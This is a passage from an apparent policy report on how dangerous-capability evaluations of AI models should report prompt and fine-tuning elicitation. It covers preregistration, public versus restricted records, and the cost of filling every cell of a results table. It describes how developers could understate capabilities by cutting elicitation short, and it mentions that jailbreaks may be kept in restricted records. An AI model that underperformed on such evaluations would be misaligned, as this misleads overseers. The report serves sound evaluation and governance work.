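Neither the Network's guidance nor Appendix 3 of the Code calls for evaluators to report the gains from prompting and fine-tuning separately. The two documents complement each other, though, because the Network has a procedure for recording each change to a prompt and the Code recognises fine-tuning as part of adequate elicitation. A future version of either could call for evaluators to record weight changes the same way as prompt changes, and to state which combinations they left out.

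### Committing to the cells in advance

An evaluator who sees the scores before deciding what to report can leave out an inconvenient cell. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a general protocol to prevent this. Evaluators set their goals, design the test, and write and register a plan before they run anything. They then document and explain any departure from the plan. The idea comes partly from medicine, where most jurisdictions require researchers to register a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan in advance.

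Evaluators can preregister their elicitation search procedure without knowing which prompt will perform best. In the specimen, they could have committed to 40 prompts, three training runs, a division of the questions, a rule for handling refusals and publication of all four cells. If a 41st prompt then looked promising, they could still test it and report that they had extended the search. PREP-Eval allows for such revisions, since evaluators are expected to return to earlier stages when they learn something new.

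Carro and colleagues worry that commercial developers will publish only flattering results, for example by leaving out benchmarks on which a system does badly. In a dangerous-capability test, the flattering result may be a low score, which a developer could get without falsifying anything by stopping the prompt search early or skipping fine-tuning. Requiring developers to publish every result would not expose this, because the missing runs would never have happened. A registered minimum level of effort would expose it, provided that someone checked whether the minimum was high enough.

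Someone outside the company also has to be able to see the registered plan. METR could not check the gpt-oss results against OpenAI's preregistered thresholds because it never saw the thresholds. The International Network describes a fuller version of preregistration, in which evaluators have the planned experiments and even a draft of the results report reviewed and approved before they start work with the model. If the draft included empty results tables, a reviewer could notice that the fine-tuning column was missing while there was still time to add it.

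### What developers publish

Developers already publish some of these items. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reported practices with the requirements of Appendix 3, covering models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In at least one case, it records flexible token limits in cyber tests, and scores based on five attempts per question in tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These details help a reader judge how much inference compute the model had, but not what a better prompt or further training would add.

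Carro and colleagues find that recent system cards from large developers also contain very little about why the developer chose its benchmarks, whether it ran others without reporting them, and whether the test data overlap with the training data. The last omission is especially serious when the developer reports a gain from fine-tuning, because overlap could account for most of that gain.

The cards and outside reports of 2026 show why a table of scores should name the version of the model tested. For several of Claude Mythos 5.1's biology tests, Anthropic reported scores from an earlier helpful-only version. When a developer does this, readers need to know how much training came between the two versions, because they may differ in ability as well as compliance. SecureBio avoided this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol by testing two versions of the same checkpoint.

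Reflection's report on Beam includes no run with a stronger cyber scaffold, and this gap could be easier to find. If the report used a table like the specimen, with a row marked "not run", readers would see at once that the company's conclusion depends partly on a judgement about an untested setup.

OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss is the closest public example of the full format. It lists a score for each stage of training but has no prompt column. It includes the detail about refusals partly because METR asked for it, which suggests that outside review before publication can improve a report as well as an experiment.

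### Reporting without publishing a recipe

A complete record of an elicitation experiment could help an attacker, because it might contain a working jailbreak, expert answers about a dangerous subject, or a prompt that more than doubles a model's score.

Most of what a reader needs to interpret a score is much less sensitive than the prompts and training answers themselves. The specimen reports that the team tried 40 prompts and trained on 1,500 expert answers, but it doesn't include the prompts or answers. The evaluators can keep the sensitive material in a restricted record and show it only to people who need to check the work.

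| Public report | Restricted record |
|---|---|
| Scores, intervals and refusal rates | Wording of the optimised prompt and any jailbreak |
| Number of prompts tried and hours spent | Full transcripts of dangerous answers |
| Number and general type of training examples | The training examples |
| Types of failure and how common they were | Details of fixes that the team found but did not apply |

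A group that has stolen a model's weights would learn from the specimen's public column that $6,000 of computing and 1,500 good examples can raise the default-prompt score by 30 points. That would tell the group that training is worthwhile and roughly how much to budget. But published research already shows that fine-tuning can raise scores, and the group would still need to obtain the examples, so the added risk is smaller. If the exact figures seem dangerous, evaluators could publish ranges, such as "under $10,000", and give the exact amounts only to reviewers.

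Delaying publication can also reduce the risk. A company that hosts a model can block a jailbreak before describing it, as software companies often do with security flaws. This doesn't work for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so details of an effective training method for such a model may need to stay restricted for much longer.

However, keeping the optimised prompt secret can hide poor work. Readers outside the company can't tell whether the prompt came from a serious search or was a sentence that someone added in five minutes. The number of prompts tried is a weak guide to the quality of the search, since 40 minor rewordings may be worth less than three different strategies. An independent reviewer therefore needs to inspect the restricted record and publish an opinion on it. METR did this for gpt-oss under a nondisclosure agreement, but OpenAI had to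 approve METR's text, so readers had to trust that the company had not removed serious criticism.

A company could also give regulators and outside evaluators the wording and training data that it leaves out of its public report. Under the Code, companies send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators must agree to protect any confidential information they receive. If the company published a cryptographic hash of the restricted record (a short code computed from the file), a reviewer who later received the file could confirm that nobody had altered it. The hash would not reveal the file's contents.

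Fine-tuning also produces weights that are more dangerous than a description, because they are a working copy of the model with its dangerous capability already increased. The Code requires companies to track all copies of unreleased weights and encrypt them in storage and in transit, and evaluators should protect tuned versions at least as well. Deleting the tuned weights after the test removes the risk of theft, but also prevents anyone from rerunning a disputed result or trying a new prompt on them. If a company can recreate the weights from a restricted record for a few thousand dollars, it loses little by deleting them. The public report should state whether the company kept or deleted the weights.

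### The cost of filling every cell

Running every combination adds little work for a short question-and-answer test, even though lack of time is the usual practical objection. A team that wants the joint score already has to find a good prompt and train the weights, so the other three cells need no second prompt search or additional training. In the specimen, those cells require 600 more answers, or at most 18 million tokens at the stated limit.

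Long cyber tasks take much more compute. UK AISI's study of inference compute set a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. At that limit, one attempt at each of the 71 challenges could take 3.55 billion tokens, and four cells could take 14.2 billion. Expert grading also takes time. If a specialist needs 20 minutes to grade each open-ended biology answer, the 600 extra answers in the specimen would take 200 hours.

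Evaluators can save money by using fewer questions in the less important cells. If the team in the specimen ran the default prompt with the tuned weights on only 100 of the 200 questions, it would need 100 fewer answers and still get a useful estimate of that cell's score. The estimate of the interaction would be less precise, because it would have to come from the 100 questions that all four cells share. At the same average scores, it would be −15 ± 16 points, so the team could no longer rule out that the gains add up.

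If the budget doesn't cover even a reduced cell, the release decision should determine which cells to run first. For a hosted model with well-protected weights, the first should be the optimised prompt on the starting weights, because skilled customers can use that combination. For an open release, it should be the optimised prompt on the tuned weights. The default prompt on the tuned weights is often the easiest cell to leave out, but it matters for an open release if someone is likely to share a tuned copy with novices.

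Without that cell, the evaluators also can't report the fine-tuning gain under the default prompt. The International Network considers two questions open: which steps evaluators with limited resources should prioritize, and whether versions of a test that need fewer resources count as good practice. Until these are settled, an outside team with eight days and no fine-tuning access can still report results for both prompts on the starting weights, mark the other two cells "no access", and limit its conclusion to people who can't change the weights.
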